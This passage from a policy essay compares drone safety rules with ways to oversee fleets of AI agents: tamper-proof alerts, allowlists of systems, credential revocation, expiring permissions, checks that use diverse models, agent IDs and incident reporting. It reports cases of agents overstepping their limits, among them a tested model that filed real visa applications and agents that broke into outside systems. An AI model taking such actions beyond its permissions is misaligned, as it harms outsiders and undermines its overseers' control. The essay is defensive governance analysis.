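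A rule could require alerts for the clear cases and for when the monitoring itself stops reporting. The alerts would have to come from software that the agents can't change. Blycha and colleagues take this approach with their escalations, which an agent could not create, suppress or avoid. If a supervisor didn't respond in time, the alert would go to someone else.

False alerts add up across a fleet of agents, as they do with drones. If each of the 200 agents takes 60 actions an hour, the fleet takes 12,000. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would raise about 12 false alerts an hour. At four minutes each, the supervisor would spend 48 minutes on them. The supervisor in the earlier example already spends 40 minutes an hour answering questions, so the total would be 88 minutes of work an hour.

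*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising many agents as a problem of dividing scarce attention among them. It recommends clear rules for when an agent should stop and ask, based on weighing the disruption of interrupting someone against the risk of an irreversible mistake. Under such rules, the system might only log a refused attempt to read a public web page, but would immediately interrupt the supervisor about a refused attempt to delete customer records.

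Other researchers doubt that alerts and approvals amount to oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build agents that control how their own work is presented, and that people can't oversee work they can't see independently. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticises OpenAI for telling users "you’re always in control", which makes the user responsible for preventing harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people can stop checking properly long before anything visibly goes wrong, and may eventually lose the skills to check.

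These criticisms are convincing for routine approvals. They apply less to a few alerts about clearly defined events, provided the company measures whether supervisors respond. It could do this with test alerts, as with drones. The agents wouldn't see these alerts, so they couldn't recognise the test and behave differently. If supervisors missed half of the test alerts, the company would have to stop treating supervisors as a reliable safeguard.

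### Separation from outsiders

Drones must stay "well clear" of other aircraft. No equivalent distance exists between an AI agent and a stranger's computer, but software can check which outside systems the agent contacts.

A recent incident shows how this could help. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted real visa applications. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

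A list of permitted systems that contained only the practice site, enforced outside the model, would have prevented this. The rule could also require an agent to stop when a permitted system is unavailable, rather than look for a substitute. An agent that compares suppliers needs to visit websites that nobody thought to list. The company could let it read unlisted websites but submit forms, log in or change data only on listed systems.

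*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes "agent channels", which would separate agents' traffic from all other digital traffic and are probably the nearest equivalent to separate airspace. A website could close its agent channel during an incident while people kept using the site normally. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* similarly compares agents to ships, which have navigation rules, tracking systems and ways to avoid collisions.

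Someone has to take on the burden of keeping agents away from outsiders, just as someone has to keep drones away from other aircraft. The FAA's proposal would put some of that burden on pilots who don't broadcast their position. The equivalent for agents would be to expect every website owner to mark where agents may not go. That would be harder to justify, because sensors add weight to a drone, while a company can restrict its agents' connections without any such drawback. The company deploying the agents should therefore have to keep them away from outsiders.

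The main weakness of this approach is that agents can do harm through contact they are allowed to make. A customer-service agent has to email customers, and it could mislead thousands of them without contacting anyone off the list. A drone 2,000 feet from a helicopter can't hit it at that moment, but no similar measurement shows that an agent's email is harmless. Separation would still address break-ins and the visa applications, where the contact itself was the problem. Consumer law would still have to deal with misleading emails, and a company shouldn't be able to cite a clean separation record as evidence that its agents treat customers fairly.

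### Permission limits and an independent stop

Permission limits are the closest match to a drone rule. Like a geofence, they don't require a supervisor to notice a problem in time. They can be stronger in one respect. Wind can push a drone across its geofence, as probably happened in Melbourne, but an agent without access to a database can't open it unless it finds a security weakness.

Capable agents find weaknesses, and people make mistakes when they set the limits. Anthropic believed it had sealed off its agents before they broke into outside systems. The Orlando light show similarly had a geofence, but it was in the wrong place. So before the agents start work, a company should test the boundary with a separate program that tries to reach forbidden systems.

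To stop agents without relying on them to cooperate, Blycha and colleagues propose cancelling the agents' credentials, which are the digital proof of what each agent may do. Other companies' software would then refuse those credentials. Cancelling a lead agent's credentials would also cancel those of every helper it had created, so nobody would need to find and stop each one.

But cancelling credentials doesn't necessarily stop the program. An unregistered copy could keep running on someone else's computer, although companies that use the system would refuse to deal with it. Other companies also take time to learn of the cancellation. Until they do, Blycha and colleagues note, the agents' owner may still be legally bound by deals made in the owner's name.

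Permissions could also expire every hour unless the control system renewed them. A drone has to land when its battery runs low, even if no one orders it to, but an agent can keep working for weeks. If permissions expired, an agent that lost contact with the control system would lose its access within an hour. A rule could require expiring permissions for any agent that can move money or change important records, along with a tested procedure for leaving unfinished tasks in a safe state.

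*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents, especially after an irreversible action, and that oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of having an autonomous agent. The first warning is correct, but a stop can still limit further harm. A drone's flight termination system serves that purpose, although it can't undo a collision either. Delaying irreversible actions would help more than stopping agents faster. If a bank held large payments for an hour, a supervisor who discovered a fault in that time could cancel them. The delay would matter little for most invoices, but it would be a problem for a business that trades shares.

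Permissions also can't cover every kind of harm. Blycha and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Noam Kolt's example of an agent that runs a profitable online business through dubious practices. Such an agent could post misleading prices while staying within a spending limit and trading only with approved partners. Blycha and colleagues propose having a second AI system judge such actions against a standard written in ordinary language, but that system might have the same blind spots as the agent.

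### Isolation of failures

Wing's waiver requires it to isolate its drones from each other's failures. A company can do the same for AI agents by dividing them into groups with separate credentials and installing updates on one group at a time. This would limit the damage from a stolen password or a bad update, but it wouldn't remove a flaw already in the model the agents all share.

Using one model to check another's work gives less protection than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that software security depends on the builder, the defender and the tester failing in different places. If one model does all three jobs, it may miss the flaws it tends to create.

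Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was worse among larger models and among models from the same company. Counting models or providers can therefore overstate a system's diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out.

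The overlap can make a large difference. Suppose a dangerous action has to pass three checks, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

If all three have exactly the same blind spots, the chance is one in ten, and the second and third checks add nothing. Real systems will usually fall in between.

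*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that how similar models appear depends on what one compares them with. For example, suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both get the 50 easy ones right, and each independently gets half of the 50 hard ones right. Each model is right 75% of the time, so a simple calculation predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the questions.

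They will match on about 75% because the same questions are easy for them. This agreement only reflects the difficulty of the questions, though it looks like a shared flaw.

But the reason for the overlap hardly matters to a company that needs a backup. Both models will be wrong on about 12.5% of the questions, twice the 6.25% that the simple calculation predicts. The company should measure how often its checker and its agents miss the same dangerous actions, using cases like the ones they will face.

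A rule could require at least one check on high-stakes actions that doesn't use a language model. For refunds, an ordinary program could confirm that the customer had paid at least the refund amount and hadn't already been refunded. This program would back up the model as the metal prongs backed up the laser on Amazon's earlier drone.

The rule could also require a company to pause a task across the fleet after two similar failures, until someone finds the cause. This would have kept a third Amazon drone from flying into the crane, though preventing the second crash would have required a pause after the first. A company might object that attackers could trigger two failures to shut down its business. It could limit that risk by pausing only the affected task. For tasks that can do serious harm, an unnecessary pause will often do less harm than letting 200 agents repeat a mistake.

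### Who answers for an agent?

People harmed by a drone can look for its registered owner. AI agents have no comparable system, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face could see the attack on its systems, while OpenAI had separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. It became clear that OpenAI's agents were responsible only when the two investigations connected. The paper proposes a standard way for a victim to send evidence of an agent's behaviour to the company running it, so that the company can quickly find the agent.

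Hadfield and colleagues describe an ID that would work like a licence plate. A company would register its agents with an independent registry, and each agent would carry a code that means little by itself. If an agent caused harm, the registry could link the code to the responsible person or company. Websites could ignore the code for harmless visits but ask for more information before a large payment.

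IDs create new risks, because thieves could steal them or attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes. Wing similarly argued in *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers* that broadcasting each drone's identity would expose customers' deliveries to surveillance. It preferred to let people look up a drone online using something like a licence plate number. The codes that Hadfield and colleagues propose should reduce this privacy problem, as long as the registry keeps the names secure.

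Regulators would also have to choose between one ID per company and one per agent. The FAA uses both approaches for drones. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, recreational pilots may use one registration number for all their drones, while pilots flying under Part 107 must register each one. For agents, a company ID would be enough to assign responsibility, but investigators would need a separate record for each agent to work out what happened.

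The simplest rule would make the company that deploys a fleet responsible for every agent in it, including copies it didn't expect. The company would have to give outsiders a contact who can stop the agents at any hour. A victim shouldn't have to work out whose software failed before anyone stops the agents. If the cause was a flaw in another company's model, it would be fair to let the deploying company recover costs from the developer, since it can't control such a flaw.

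### Borrowing aviation's incident reports

For years, people have proposed borrowing aviation's reporting systems for AI. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes an AI Incident Database modelled partly on aviation records. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for compulsory reporting after deployment, arguing that advanced AI is as critical to national security as aviation or nuclear power.

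The most detailed industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose unauthorised access to other people's systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. They would send SAFE an initial confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days when appropriate, and report on their fixes within 90 days. A company would have to report an incident even if it believed the agent was in a simulation.

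SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots about mistakes and near misses. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software controlling an agent could serve as its flight recorder, because it has access to everything the agent does. Members would keep the agent's instructions, actions and permissions as evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases usually lack sensitive material that investigators might need, such as the agent's written reasoning.

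Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, supports the comparison but thinks SAFE leaves out the most important part, a public body in the role NASA plays for aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he recalls entering restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of an instruction to stay out. He reported the mistake to NASA because it could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the result, and because reporting gave him limited immunity. Under SAFE, governments would only observe. Accascina wants individual reports to remain confidential but the lessons to be public by default.

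One of his readers raised a stronger objection. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, but an AI overseer may know only what companies choose to disclose. Recent experience supports this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*.

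The law has gaps even when an incident becomes public. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training and testing, and independent investigations of serious cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a similar proposal by Chatzipanagiotis, who would separate reporting from liability and give investigations to an independent authority, as US aviation does with the NTSB.

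The US government has started to set up incident reporting for AI. Hoefer reports that a White House task force told AI developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

Companies may worry that their reports will help people sue them. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that this could make a reporting system hard to introduce. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replies that participation would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably. That may be true for a company that fixed the problem, but a report could also prove that another company knew about a danger and did nothing. SAFE offers no legal protection for disclosures. GovAI suggests trying such protection on a small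 scale, which seems sensible if the protection covers prompt, honest reports and doesn't shield a company from claims by its victims.

Some researchers doubt how well the comparison with aviation fits. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* notes that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, while people can use AI in any setting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI changes quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. These are good reasons not to copy aviation's categories, but a regulator could still require reports of a few clear events, such as unauthorised access or an agent that continues after someone has tried to stop it.

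A count of reports wouldn't show which fleets are safer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that even NASA's voluntary reports can't show how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. Regulators would also need to know how many actions the agents take, a figure comparable to the flight hours that drone companies would have to report under the proposed Part 108. If one company reports ten unauthorised actions out of 50 million and another reports five out of one million, the second has half as many incidents but 25 times the rate. Hadfield and colleagues propose regular reports, perhaps quarterly, on how AI models behave after release, and these could include the total number of actions.

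Reporting duties for large AI companies would still miss many agents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want independent reporting for freely available models too. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. Whoever released such a worm would be unlikely to register it or report an incident. Blycha and colleagues suggest that banks and websites could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but this wouldn't stop a worm that breaks in.
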